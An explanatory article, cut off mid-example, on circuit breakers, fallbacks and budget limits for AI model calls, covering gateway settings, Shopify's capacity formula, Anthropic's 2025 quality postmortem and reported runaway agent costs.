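# Circuit breakers in AI systems: automatic stops, human oversight and dependence on outside suppliers

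## How an automatic stop works

A circuit breaker automatically blocks further calls or actions once a measured quantity, such as errors or spending, crosses a limit, and it can be reset afterwards. Engineers put circuit breakers around AI models for the same reason they put them around databases and payment services. Software may call a model many times a second, so a person can't stop the calls by hand quickly enough when the model fails.

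Microsoft's *Deploy models for scoring in batch endpoints*, a tutorial for the company's Azure cloud, describes a batch job with a simple automatic stop. A model works through folders of image files, each showing a digit, and records which digit it is. Some files may fail, perhaps because they are damaged. The job counts those failures, and a setting called the error threshold determines how many it ignores. If the threshold is 50, the job continues through the fiftieth failure and stops at the fifty-first, whether or not anyone is watching. The tutorial's sample sets the threshold to −1, which turns the stop off, so the job continues even if every image fails.

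A breaker that simply ends a job is crude, because somebody has to submit a new job before work can resume. A model that serves customers all day needs a breaker that also provides a way to restart it.

### What a breaker needs

The designer of a circuit breaker has to decide what to measure, over what window, what threshold trips the breaker, and how many observations it needs before it can trip. The designer also has to decide what the breaker does when it trips, for how long, and how it restarts.

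A circuit breaker usually counts failed calls, but there is no standard definition of a failure. Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, a component for Java programs, by default counts every error that a call throws, and can also count slow calls. The breaker from WunderGraph, a company that makes a router for web services, counts only network failures and calls that overrun a time limit, so a reply reading "server error" counts as a success. Under either definition, a call also succeeds when an AI model promptly returns an invented answer, so such answers never trip the breaker. To make it stop on bad answers, someone has to build a separate check on the answers and report the ones it rejects to the breaker as failures.

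The window is the stretch of recent history over which the breaker counts. It can be a number of calls, such as the last 20, or a length of time. WunderGraph gives the example of a 60-second window split into five 12-second buckets, with the oldest dropped as each new one begins. Both kinds of window work less well on a service that gets few calls, because the last 20 calls may reach back to yesterday and the last 60 seconds may contain hardly any.

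The threshold is the limit at which the breaker acts, or trips. Some thresholds are counts. In *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler (2014) suggests that one breaker might tolerate ten timeouts but only three failed connections. In *Network Transport Circuit Breakers*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's guidance for internet traffic, Fairhurst (2017) prefers a rate, such as more than 10% of data lost. Fairhurst also recommends waiting until several successive measurements exceed the threshold, so that a brief problem does not trip the breaker.

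A failure rate means little when it is based on only a few calls, so circuit breakers can require a minimum number of observations before they act on it. If the minimum is ten calls, Resilience4j's breaker does not trip even if the first nine all fail. *Configure a Circuit Breaker*, a manual page for the database client Valkey GLIDE, describes a minimum counted in errors instead of calls, with a default of 50.

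The action is usually to refuse further calls immediately. The cooldown is how long the breaker refuses calls before it lets test calls through. The default is 60 seconds in Resilience4j and five seconds in Valkey GLIDE. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for software designers, suggests starting with a cooldown of a few seconds and increasing it to a few minutes if the fault persists. The restart rule sets how many test calls must succeed before normal traffic resumes.

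### One outage, step by step

An automatic circuit breaker has three states. It lets calls through when closed, blocks them when open, and lets a few through when half-open to test whether the fault has gone. The names come from electrical circuits, where current flows when the circuit is closed, so an open breaker, unlike an open door, lets nothing through.

Suppose an insurer's software sends each incoming letter to an outside language model for a summary. Its breaker tracks the last 20 calls and trips when at least 50% of them have failed, as long as at least ten calls have finished. After a 30-second cooldown, three test calls must all succeed before normal calls resume. The software has just started up.

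1. Closed. The first three calls fail. The failure rate is 100%, but three calls are fewer than ten, so the breaker does not act.
2. Closed. Calls 4 to 20 succeed. At call 10 the rate counts for the first time, at 3 failures in 10, or 30%. By call 20 the window is full and the rate is down to 15%.
3. Closed. The model goes down, and every call from number 21 on fails. Each new call pushes the oldest out of the window. The three early failures leave first, so the rate holds at 15% until call 23 and then climbs by five points a call.
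4. Closed to open. Call 30 fails. The window now holds calls 11 to 30, with ten failures in 20, and the breaker trips.
5. Open. For 30 seconds no call reaches the model. The software gets an immediate refusal for each letter and puts the letter in a queue for staff.
6. Open to half-open. The cooldown ends and test calls go out, while all other letters still go to the queue. The first test succeeds and the second fails.
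7. Half-open to open. One failed test is enough. A new 30-second cooldown begins.
8. Open to half-open to closed. After the second cooldown three test calls succeed. The breaker closes, its count starts again from zero, and all letters go to the model.

Microsoft and WunderGraph describe the strict rule used in step 7. Resilience4j instead applies the ordinary threshold to the test calls. Under that rule, one failure in three (33%) would have let the breaker close one cooldown earlier, possibly with the fault still there.

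Microsoft says the half-open state protects a recovering service, which may be able to handle only a limited volume of requests and can fail again if it receives too many. Valkey GLIDE gives up some of that protection to recover faster. After its cooldown, it lets all traffic through, and the breaker closes after three successes in a row or reopens if a request fails.

### From house wiring to software

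When people plug too many appliances into one circuit, the wires heat up. The heat grows with the square of the current, so twice the current makes four times the heat. Michael Nygard, a software engineer, begins his explanation of software circuit breakers with this problem, in a passage that appears online as O'Reilly's *Circuit Breaker*. A fuse cuts the current by melting, and then somebody has to replace it. A breaker cuts the current with a switch that the householder can flip back. In many household breakers, a metal strip bends slowly under a mild overload, which gives the brief surge of a starting motor time to pass, while a magnet reacts at once to a short circuit.

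Nygard set out the circuit breaker pattern in *Release It!*, which Oldwood (2014) dates to 2007. People usually credit him with the idea, though Fowler says only that he "popularized" it. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes that "it's not clear that's the actual origin", but adds that he did not have the book to hand to check whether Nygard credits someone else. By February 2008, Nygard (2008) was pointing readers of his blog to another programmer's version in C#, and by 2014 Fowler could list free versions in several languages, including Netflix's Hystrix. Fairhurst records that network engineers had meanwhile been building breakers ad hoc, without common guidance on when to use them.

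Fowler points out that a household breaker stays off until a person resets it, while a software breaker can try the connection again and reset itself. Stock exchanges also use the term "circuit breaker" for a halt in trading when prices fall too far, where the stakes are much larger.

The term "circuit breaker" has a second meaning in AI research. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a training method that alters a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output. This method differs from a control outside the model that measures a quantity and blocks calls.

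### Similar controls

Several other controls also act when a limit is reached. They differ in what they do then, and most of all in how they handle the next call.

| Control | At the limit | The next call |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Gives up waiting for one call | Goes out as usual |
| Retry | Sends a failed call again, up to a set number of times | Goes out as usual |
| Rate limit | Refuses or delays calls above a set number per minute or day, even if all are succeeding | Passes when the allowance renews |
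| Alert | Sends a message to a person | Goes out as usual until the person acts |
| Kill switch | Has no limit of its own; a person triggers it | Stays blocked until a person restores service |
| Circuit breaker | Blocks all further calls | Gets an immediate refusal until the restart rule allows it |

Most systems combine timeouts, retries and circuit breakers. The digit-reading job has a 30-second timeout for each small batch of images and allows up to three retries, both separate from the error threshold that ends the job. Retries can work against a breaker. Brooker argues that overload often triggers retries, which then make it worse by adding traffic. Microsoft advises sending retries through the breaker and giving up on them once the breaker indicates a lasting fault. Long timeouts also cause problems, because a breaker that counts timeouts cannot count one until the wait is over, and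 other calls pile up in the meantime.

One company's rate limit can trip another company's circuit breaker even when the service behind it is working. A model supplier, a company that sells access to an AI model, may refuse a customer's excess calls with the error code 429, "too many requests", and the customer's breaker may treat those refusals as failures. In Microsoft's worked example, which concerns a database, the first 429 trips the breaker. This is a small example of third-party risk, the risk an organisation takes on by depending on outside suppliers and their subcontractors. The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes between a provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, who uses it under their own authority. An insurer that uses a bought-in claims system is a deployer, whoever supplies the model inside it.

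Fowler and Microsoft both say staff should be able to trip or reset a breaker by hand, which in effect adds a kill switch to the automatic stop. Resilience4j has one state that refuses every call and another, called "disabled", that admits every call. The breaker records no measurements in either state and doesn't leave either one by itself. If an engineer disables a breaker to get through a busy afternoon, it stays disabled until someone changes it back.

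A circuit breaker can measure spending instead of errors. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools and other software. A budget limit on an agent is a circuit breaker if it blocks the next step once total spending crosses the limit, rather than only emailing the account holder an alert.

### While the breaker is open

After an automatic stop, the system still has to handle the work that keeps arriving. It uses a fallback, which can be another model, a simpler rule, a person or a refusal. Fowler's examples are a card payment that waits in a queue for later authorisation and a page that shows slightly stale data. Microsoft adds the option of logging each refused request and replaying it when the service returns, which would suit the insurer's letters but not a customer waiting in a chat window.

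Blocking new calls does not undo earlier ones. A stopped system is in a safe state if it does no further harm, including through actions it has already started. For a model that only writes summaries, refusing calls is nearly enough to achieve this. But an agent stopped halfway through booking travel may have paid for the flight without booking the hotel, in which case the stop itself causes a loss. A breaker also may not stop calls that are already under way. If 20 callers reach a closed Resilience4j breaker at the same time, all 20 go ahead, even if its window holds only 15 calls. If the breaker trips a moment later, it rejects only subsequent calls. Fairhurst describes a similar gap in broadcasts from one sender to many receivers, where tripping the breaker cuts off downstream traffic but the sender keeps transmitting as far as the first router.

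A circuit breaker can itself fail. If its counter crashes or its measurements stop arriving, it may let calls pass unchecked, which engineers call failing open, or block them, which is called failing closed. These terms clash with the names of the breaker's states, because a breaker that fails open behaves as if it were stuck in the closed state. Fairhurst has network breakers fail closed, treating missing measurements as a reason to trip because heavy congestion may have kept them from arriving. The same choice applies to other safety components. When a filter that checks a model's output fails, for example, the service can either stop (failing closed) or run without the filter (failing open).

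### Choosing the threshold

A false trip is a stop when nothing was wrong enough to justify it. A missed trip is a stop that was needed but came late or not at all. Lowering the threshold reduces missed trips but causes more false ones, and raising it does the reverse. No setting eliminates both, because a healthy service and a failing one can produce the same numbers for a while. For example, three failures in ten calls may be bad luck or the start of an outage.

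Valkey GLIDE's settings illustrate the trade-off between missing a fault and blocking calls that would have succeeded. Its database can spread data over several machines. If one of five machines fails, about a fifth of calls fail, and the breaker stays closed at its default threshold of 50%. The developers intend this because the other four machines are still answering. For users whose data is on the failed machine, however, the breaker has failed to trip when it should. A threshold of 15% would catch the fault but also cut off everyone else. Brooker objects that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones in this way.

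The same breaker ignores timeouts by default, but dead machines in a cluster show up mainly as timeouts. Unless someone turns on the setting that counts them, the breaker can stay closed through a long outage at almost any threshold.

Where the threshold matters, the right level depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For a model that drafts replies for call-centre staff, a false trip means some extra typing and a missed trip means some frozen screens, so a moderate threshold is enough. But for an agent that issues refunds, one missed trip might do as much harm as a hundred false ones. In that case, a breaker that stops the agent wrongly fifty times for every real fault it catches is still worth having, provided that the staff who deal with the false stops do not switch it off.

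Setting the length of the cooldown requires a similar judgement. Microsoft warns that if a breaker stays open too long, it keeps refusing calls after the fault has cleared, and if it tests too soon, it can switch back and forth between states.

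## Calls to a failing AI model

Many applications reach an AI model through a gateway, which is software that routes each request to one or more models. The insurer from the earlier example might list one supplier's model first and a second supplier's as the fallback. When the first model fails, the gateway can send the letters to the second without any change to the insurer's own software. A gateway is a convenient place for a circuit breaker because every call passes through it and it can usually send calls elsewhere.

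### What the gateway counts as a failure

Every reply on the web carries a three-digit status code, and gateways mostly use these codes to count failures. LiteLLM's *Error Reference*, part of the manual for one such gateway, explains the main ones. Code 408 means that a call timed out, 429 that the caller has sent too many requests or spent too much, and 503 that the supplier replied that it was overloaded or unavailable. Code 500 covers both errors inside the supplier's service and failures to connect to it. LiteLLM advises callers to wait and try again after any of these. Other codes, such as 400 for a malformed request, mean that the caller has to correct something before trying again.

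A breaker should count the errors that help predict whether the next call will fail. If one letter is too long for the model, the next may still go through, but if the supplier has rejected the insurer's account key, every call will fail until someone replaces the key. LiteLLM therefore lets users set how many errors of each type to allow. One sample in its *Health Check Driven Routing* removes a model at the first rejected key, the third timeout or the sixth rate-limit refusal.

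Default settings can leave out important failures. Portkey, another gateway, counts only status codes above 500 by default, according to its settings page, *Circuit Breaker*. This excludes rate-limit refusals (429) and, read literally, 500 itself, unless the user adds them. Portkey's example adds 401, 429 and 500.

LiteLLM returns error code 429 both when a supplier refuses excess calls and when a team has used up a budget that its own company set in the gateway. An application has to read the text of the error as well as the code to keep its circuit breaker from tripping when that budget runs out.

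Some failed calls return status code 200, which means success. Models often stream an answer a few words at a time, and the status code goes out before the first words. If the model fails halfway through, the gateway can no longer change the code. LiteLLM instead adds an error message at the end of the stream, and warns that a program which checks only the code will record the cut-off answer as a success. The insurer would then file an incomplete summary, and its breaker would not count the failure.

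### How a model leaves the routing and comes back

The LiteLLM gateway counts failures separately for each deployment, its term for a route to a model. Two accounts with the same supplier, for example, are two deployments of one model. In a sample from LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, a deployment that fails more than three calls within 30 seconds gets no traffic for the next 30 seconds. The other deployments of the same model take over, and if they fail too, the gateway moves to a different model.

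Under this arrangement, some users have to experience failures before the gateway reacts. LiteLLM can also test each deployment in the background and remove one that fails before any user reaches it. By default, one failed test is enough for removal. Operators can allow more failures, but the failure counter expires after the cooldown, which is five seconds by default, while the background tests run every 300 seconds. With these defaults, the counter resets before the next test, so a deployment could fail every test and the tests alone would never trip a breaker that tolerates one or more failures. LiteLLM's manual recommends making the cooldown longer than the interval between tests.

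The gateways also differ in how they return a model to service. Portkey's breaker closes automatically after a cooldown of at least 30 seconds, so the next users' requests test whether the model has recovered. Microsoft says traffic also resumes after a set time in API Management, its Azure gateway service. In its example, three server errors within an hour stop calls to a model for an hour. At 10,000 calls an hour, that is a failure rate of 0.03%, which many healthy services would exceed. Microsoft also warns that its Azure OpenAI service may respond to an overload with a 429 error and an instruction to wait as long as a day. It advises users to set the breaker to follow that instruction, so a burst of traffic one morning could in principle remove a model until the next.

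OpenRouter, a hosted gateway service, moves a supplier that has had a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the queue instead of blocking it, and still tries it if all the others fail. Among the rest, it favours cheaper suppliers, weighting each by the inverse square of its price, so a supplier that charges $1 comes first about nine times as often as one that charges $3.

If every route has failed, the gateway must either refuse calls or send them to a model that is probably down. Portkey bypasses its breakers in this case and uses all the routes again. LiteLLM does the same when background tests control the routing, and otherwise returns an error with the number of seconds left to wait. Bypassing gives each caller some chance of an answer, but it also sends full traffic to recovering services, which breakers are meant to prevent.

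Even a successful switch to another supplier can lose the first model's reasoning. Some models return their reasoning in encrypted form so that the application can send it back with the next question. A second supplier cannot decrypt it, so LiteLLM drops what the new model cannot read and, at best, passes on a readable summary. The new model then has to start its reasoning again in the middle of a task. The gateway can also fail. OpenRouter reports that a database fault took down its routing for about 50 minutes in August 2025. LiteLLM has since put a circuit breaker around Redis, a fast data store that its gateway depends on. The breaker trips after five failures and tests again after 60 seconds.

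### Shopify's tuning study

Each of a breaker's test calls ties up the software that makes it. Shopify, which hosts online shops, calculated how much capacity its own servers lose this way. Those servers read short-lived data, such as shoppers' sessions, from many separate Redis data stores. Each store has its own breaker, so that one failed store does not cut off the rest.

In Shopify's example, one server process has two threads, so it can do two things at once. The process uses 42 data stores, all of which are down in the worst case. A breaker trips after three errors, stays open for 2 seconds and then sends a test call, which waits up to 0.25 seconds for a reply. When the test fails, the cycle begins again. With these settings, the process would need 263% extra capacity to keep serving its normal traffic, so in practice the shop is down.

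Shopify then cut the timeout for test calls to 0.05 seconds, because its measurements showed that 99% of requests to a healthy store finish within that time. It also lengthened the cooldown to 30 seconds. These two changes reduced the extra capacity needed to 4%. Shopify's target was below 30%, to leave room for ordinary changes in traffic.

One formula reproduces both figures:

extra capacity = (failing services × test timeout) ÷ (cooldown × threads)

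The first settings give (42 × 0.25) ÷ (2 × 2) = 2.625, or 263%. The second give (42 × 0.05) ÷ (30 × 2) = 0.035, or about 4%. The longer cooldown divides the result by 15, and the shorter timeout divides it by another 5. The number of successes needed to close the breaker does not affect the result here, because a single failed test opens it again. Shopify's author first included that number, then corrected the equation. He also reports that a live test closely matched the prediction, but gives no figures.

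With the new settings, a session store that recovers just after a failed test stays cut off for up to 30 seconds instead of two. One healthy reply in a hundred also takes longer than 0.05 seconds, so a test occasionally fails after the fault has gone. Shopify can accept these drawbacks because it has a good fallback, which is to load the page without the shopper's session when the store is down.

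The formula describes a long outage but omits the first minutes, before the breakers trip. If 40 stores have failed, each call times out after one second and each breaker trips after three errors, a process that handles calls one at a time waits at least two minutes before all its breakers are open. Requiring fewer errors would shorten the wait but cause more false trips.

Napkin Math's *Napkin Problem 11* (2020), a newsletter by an engineer who worked on the same system, says "Your circuit breaker is almost certainly configured wrong." In its example, a simpler breaker needs three new failures after every cooldown before it stops calls again. If each failure takes five seconds and the cooldown lasts 15, the server spends half its time waiting and runs at about 50% of capacity. According to the newsletter, engineers usually discover such a mistake in their next outage.

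### The formula with a model's timeouts

A healthy data store answers in milliseconds, but a model may need a minute to write a long answer, so applications wait much longer before they give up on a model. TritonAI, an AI service at the University of California San Diego, gives its users sample code with a 60-second timeout. LiteLLM's *Router* gives example timeouts of 30 and 300 seconds. The table applies the formula to these timeouts, on the assumption that the test call has the same timeout as an ordinary call.

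| What has failed | Test timeout | Cooldown | Threads | Extra capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 data stores, before tuning | 0.25 s | 2 s | 2 | 263% |
| 42 data stores, after tuning | 0.05 s | 30 s | 2 | 4% |
| One model | 30 s | 60 s | 2 | 25% |
| One model | 60 s | 60 s | 2 | 50% |
| One model | 300 s | 60 s | 2 | 250% |
| One model, with a short test | 5 s | 60 s | 2 | 4% |

One failed model with a five-minute timeout takes up almost as much capacity as 42 failed data stores did before Shopify tuned its breakers. The formula assumes that a waiting thread does nothing else, which is too pessimistic for some AI applications. Many programs can keep several model calls open on a single thread, and LiteLLM supports this. Such a program is limited by the number of calls it may have open at once. If that limit is ten, a 60-second test takes up about 10% of it instead of 50%.

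Shopify's remedy also works for models if the test is a separate request with a very short answer, because a model cannot be expected to summarize a letter in full within five seconds. LiteLLM runs its tests in the background, so no user waits for them. But a model that replies promptly to a one-line test may still fail on a 40-page letter, in which case the breaker closes too early.

Long timeouts also delay the breaker's first trip. If a program makes one call at a time, three timeouts in a row take three minutes with a 60-second timeout and 15 minutes with a 300-second timeout. A rule that requires more than three failures within 30 seconds would never trip on these timeouts, because they occur at most once a minute. For tools that an agent calls, AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* suggests combining two rules, so that the breaker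 trips at 50% errors within 60 seconds or at five timeouts in a row. It then tests again after 30 seconds. The second rule covers slow failures, which would rarely produce enough errors within 60 seconds to trip the first, but with 60-second timeouts it still takes five minutes to trip.

TritonAI warns that a retry may produce a second answer and a second charge, because the model may have finished the first answer after the caller stopped waiting.

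### False trips and failures that come together

Even a healthy model fails occasionally, and a breaker with a low threshold will sometimes trip on these failures, which is called a false trip. Suppose that 5% of calls fail, independently of one another, and that a breaker trips after three failures in a row. The chance that three given calls all fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 12.5 in 100,000. Four failures in a row contain two sets of three but cause only one trip, so the actual rate is slightly lower, at about 12 false trips for every 100,000 calls.

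An application that makes 100,000 calls a day and has a 60-second cooldown would therefore spend about 12 minutes a day on the fallback unnecessarily. If the rule required five failures in a row, a false trip would occur about once in 3.4 million calls, or roughly once a month. Chuizi AI, a small gateway company, sets its threshold at five instead of three to avoid tripping on temporary errors.

Estimates of false trips depend on how the breaker counts errors. Shopify's breaker counts errors within a period of time, and successes in between do not reset the count. A process that makes five calls a second to a store makes 150 in 30 seconds. If 0.1% of calls time out, the chance of three or more timeouts among those 150 is about one in 2,000. A day contains 2,880 such periods, so with a threshold of three the process could expect more than one false trip a day. Shopify calculates the probability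 of a false trip as one in a billion for the same timeout rate and threshold, but that is the chance that three given calls all time out.

A larger problem is the assumption that failures are independent, because failures with a common cause arrive in clusters. In January 2026 a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud was using about 18,000 tokens a minute (tokens are the fragments of words in which suppliers measure usage). Its quota was 3 million, yet the service kept refusing its calls with the code 429. A Microsoft moderator explained on Microsoft Q&A (2026) that the refusals came from a limit on capacity that many customers share at peak times.

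Clustering can change how often a breaker trips even when the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose a model fails 1% of calls most of the time and 81% of calls during bad spells, which make up 5% of its traffic. The average failure rate is still 5%. In calm periods, three failures in a row occur only about once in a million calls. In a bad spell, they occur within about five calls on average. The number of trips therefore depends on the number of bad spells. If 5,000 of 100,000 calls fall in a single bad spell, the breaker trips early and rightly stays open. If they are spread over 500 spells of ten calls each, it may trip hundreds of times, and most of those spells will end before the cooldown does. An engineer choosing a threshold needs a record of when past failures occurred as well as how many there were.

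Retries make the clustering worse. If an application retries a failed call twice within a second, one brief fault can supply all three failures.

Portkey's *Retries, fallbacks, and circuit breakers in LLM apps* points out that a fallback on the same infrastructure as the first model can fail in the same way. If two models are each unavailable 1% of the time, both are down 0.01% of the time when their failures are independent, but 1% of the time when they share the cause of every outage. In the second case, the fallback does not reduce downtime. LiteLLM's first example of a fallback places both models on Azure, so the fallback would help with a fault in one model but might not help with a fault in Azure.

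### Partial failures and separate breakers

Brooker objects that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones. He gives the example of a database that keeps names from A to H on one machine, I to R on a second and S to Z on a third. If a convention for people called Aaron overloads the first machine, calls about Jane and Tracy still work. A breaker around the whole database would either trip and block those calls unnecessarily, or not trip and do nothing for the Aarons. To act correctly, it would have to predict from the details of each call whether that call is likely to succeed. Brooker argues that the calling software cannot know enough about the inside of the service to do this.

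AI suppliers also have partial failures. One model may run short of capacity, or one region may go down, while the supplier's other models and regions work normally. A single breaker for the whole supplier would block those too.

The usual answer is to use several smaller breakers. Chuizi AI keeps one for each model, LiteLLM counts failures for each deployment, and AWS recommends a separate cutoff for each tool an agent uses. This addresses Brooker's objection where the customer can see the divisions. For example, an insurer with a breaker for each model in each region can keep using a model in Dublin when the same model fails in Frankfurt.

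Splitting one breaker into several makes each slower to trip, because each handles fewer calls. Suppose the insurer makes 1,000 calls an hour, and a breaker needs at least ten calls before it can trip. A single breaker would reach ten calls in 36 seconds. If the insurer divides its traffic evenly over four models and three regions, with a breaker for each combination, each of the 12 breakers needs more than seven minutes to reach ten calls. When the whole supplier goes down, all 12 have to trip separately, and calls fail at each one until it does. Each then sends its own test calls, so the number of failing services in Shopify's formula rises from one to 12.

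Running several copies of a gateway may unintentionally divide the failure count further. Large gateways run this way, and in Microsoft's API Management each copy counts only the failures among the requests it handles. With ten copies and a threshold of three failures, a model can fail 20 times before the circuit breaker trips in any copy, if the failures are evenly spread.

Partial failures also make it harder to decide when a model has recovered. If a model fails 90% of calls, a single test call has a 10% chance of succeeding and closing the breaker too early. Shopify shows that requiring three successes in a row reduces this chance to 0.1%.

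Separate breakers do not help when a fault affects only some requests and customers can't tell those requests from the others. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sent some requests to the wrong group of servers.

### Wrong answers without an error

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. The calls still succeeded, so a breaker that counted errors would not have tripped.

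The first fault began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers that the company was preparing for very long inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because the system tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same server.

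The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a user asking a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. It also caused obvious mistakes in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault was in the step where the model picks its next token. Anthropic's software uses a shortcut to find the most probable tokens that sometimes returned completely wrong results. A temporary repair from December 2024 hid the problem until late August, when Anthropic removed the repair because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault appeared and disappeared with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku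 3.5 and thought it might also have affected two other models.

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first fault began, but the correction did not reach every platform until 18 September. Users were affected in the meantime. They were also the ones who reported the problem, and people at Anthropic then found and reversed the changes by hand. *Model output quality* (2025), the notice on Anthropic's public status page, marked the incident as resolved on 17 September.

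Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, and it released changes to a small group of users first. But the tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Results also varied considerably between runs, which made a small decline hard to see. Complaints in early August looked like normal feedback. When they rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's change in load balancing. Different faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read.

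The share of requests affected also depended on how a customer reached the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A customer who compared the same model through two routes might have noticed a problem they would have missed using only one.

Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It had a similar problem the following spring. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes in March and April 2026 made Claude Code worse but did not affect the model service that other companies call. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Only a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. Another was a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been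 idle for over an hour. Many of Anthropic's staff had been using versions of the program that differed from the public one (InfoQ, 2026).

A user outside the company measured the decline without grading any answers. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in her audit. Still, software can easily count, for example, how many files the model reads before each edit, and a circuit breaker could use that number. But the number can also change for harmless reasons, such as users bringing simpler tasks.

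### How many answers to check

OpenRouter says its fallback never starts when a model returns nonsense with code 200, and it tells customers to validate the answers themselves. Some checks take so little computing that they can run on every answer. A short program can look for Thai characters in a reply to an English question, and Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters after the second fault. Judging whether a summary is accurate is harder and takes a person or another model, so most companies could afford to grade only a sample.

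A larger sample lets the breaker detect a smaller decline. Suppose 95% of the insurer's summaries normally pass, and a fault lowers this to 90%. The insurer grades a sample every hour, and the breaker trips if the sample's pass rate is more than three standard errors below 95%. The standard error measures how far a sample's pass rate typically differs from the true rate by chance. For a pass rate p and n graded summaries, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

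With 100 answers, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the breaker trips below 88.5%. After the fault, the true rate is 90%, still above that limit, so the breaker trips only when a sample falls below the limit by chance, which happens in about 30% of checks. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is 0.7 points and the limit rises to 92.9%, so the same fault trips the breaker in 99.9% of checks.

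The smaller sample can still be useful. If each hourly check has a 30% chance of catching the fault, the breaker will trip after three or four hours on average, which might be acceptable for summaries that staff read later. It would also trip falsely about once every 230 checks, or roughly every ten days.

Smaller declines are much harder to catch. If the pass rate falls from 95% to 92%, the insurer would notice in only about 10% of checks that grade 100 answers, and in about 87% of checks that grade 1,000. In its early weeks, Anthropic's first fault misrouted 0.8% of requests, which would have lowered a 95% pass rate by less than one point even if every misrouted answer had been bad. The insurer would need to grade about 7,400 answers in each check for an even chance of noticing. In the worst hour, 16% of requests were misrouted. Grading 100 answers would almost certainly have been enough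 if all the misrouted answers had been bad, but if only a quarter were, the pass rate would have fallen by about four points and the insurer would have missed it in most checks of that size.

These figures hold only if bad answers are spread evenly over all users. Because Anthropic's system kept sending the same users to the same servers, some customers got many bad answers and others got none. An average over all customers hides this difference. Grading each customer's answers separately would reveal it, but would require a full-size sample for each customer, just as each of the insurer's 12 breakers needs its own ten calls.

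The right threshold also depends on the quality of the fallback. If the second model's summaries pass 88% of the time, switching to it when the first model's pass rate falls to 90% makes the service worse. The insurer has to grade the fallback in advance, on the same kind of letters, and set the breaker to trip only when the first model performs worse than the second.

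## Agents that keep spending

An agent can run up a large bill without a single failed call. It chooses its own next step and keeps calling the model until it decides that the task is finished, and the supplier charges for the answers. A breaker that counts errors would not stop it, so the breaker has to measure money, steps or progress instead.

### The reported bills

The most widely repeated case comes from GetOnStack, a company whose four agents researched market data. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), a summary of the company's own account, one agent sent another a request for help, the second replied with a request for clarification, and neither had a rule for ending the exchange. The exchange continued for 11 days before anyone noticed. The company put its total cost at $47,000 over four weeks. The system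 had no limit on steps or spending, and no alert for rising costs.

The $47,000 figure is unverified. The weekly costs in ZenML's summary are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to only $25,658. ZenML warns that the account promotes GetOnStack's own product, which includes spending limits. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to a Medium post that the website Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse* gives the same figure in a different story, about sub-agents in Claude Code.

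A second case is also unverified, with even less evidence behind it. freeCodeCamp, a programming tutorial site, says that a Claude Code agent caught in a recursion cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025, but it gives no source and there is no first-hand account. That same month, Anthropic said in an announcement quoted by Willison that one user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage", but nothing shows that the two are connected.

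*I Let My AI Agent Run Overnight. It Cost $437* (Magicrails) is a first-hand account of a smaller case, though it is also an advertisement by the developer of a tool for stopping agents. The agent was supposed to summarize 1,200 legal documents. Instead, it requested the list of files 14,000 times, at about three cents a call, and got the same 1,200 names each time. A rate limit slowed it down, and a token quota then stopped it.

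Kelly's *AI Agent Circuit Breakers* retells this as a "retry loop" from April 2026 in which the calls were "all failing". If so, an ordinary error-rate breaker could have stopped the agent within minutes. But in the developer's own account there were no errors, so the breaker would never have tripped.

CopilotKit, a company that makes software for building agents, published a more detailed account in *Switching to Fable 5* (Ritter, 2026). Its engineers had switched their coding agents to Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. In one day, five ordinary sessions produced 44,796 turns (exchanges with the model) and 2,122 sub-agents. A normal session takes a few hundred turns. The company estimates the cost at $22,000, or about 49 cents a turn. Kilo's *This Slash Command Was Quietly Costing Me $800 a Day* describes a similar loop, in which no single call looked expensive.

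A researcher named Khan catalogued 63 budget overruns from 2023 to 2026, according to Vaughan (2026), who writes about OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI. Khan found that most software for building agents counts tokens against a budget but does not enforce it.

### A budget breaker, step by step

A budget breaker blocks any call that could take total spending above a limit. Suppose an agent has a $100 budget and uses a model that costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the prices Anhaia gives for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent is about to send 100,000 tokens, and its software limits the answer to 8,000.

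1. Estimate. The input will cost $0.30 and the longest possible answer $0.12, so the call can cost at most $0.42.
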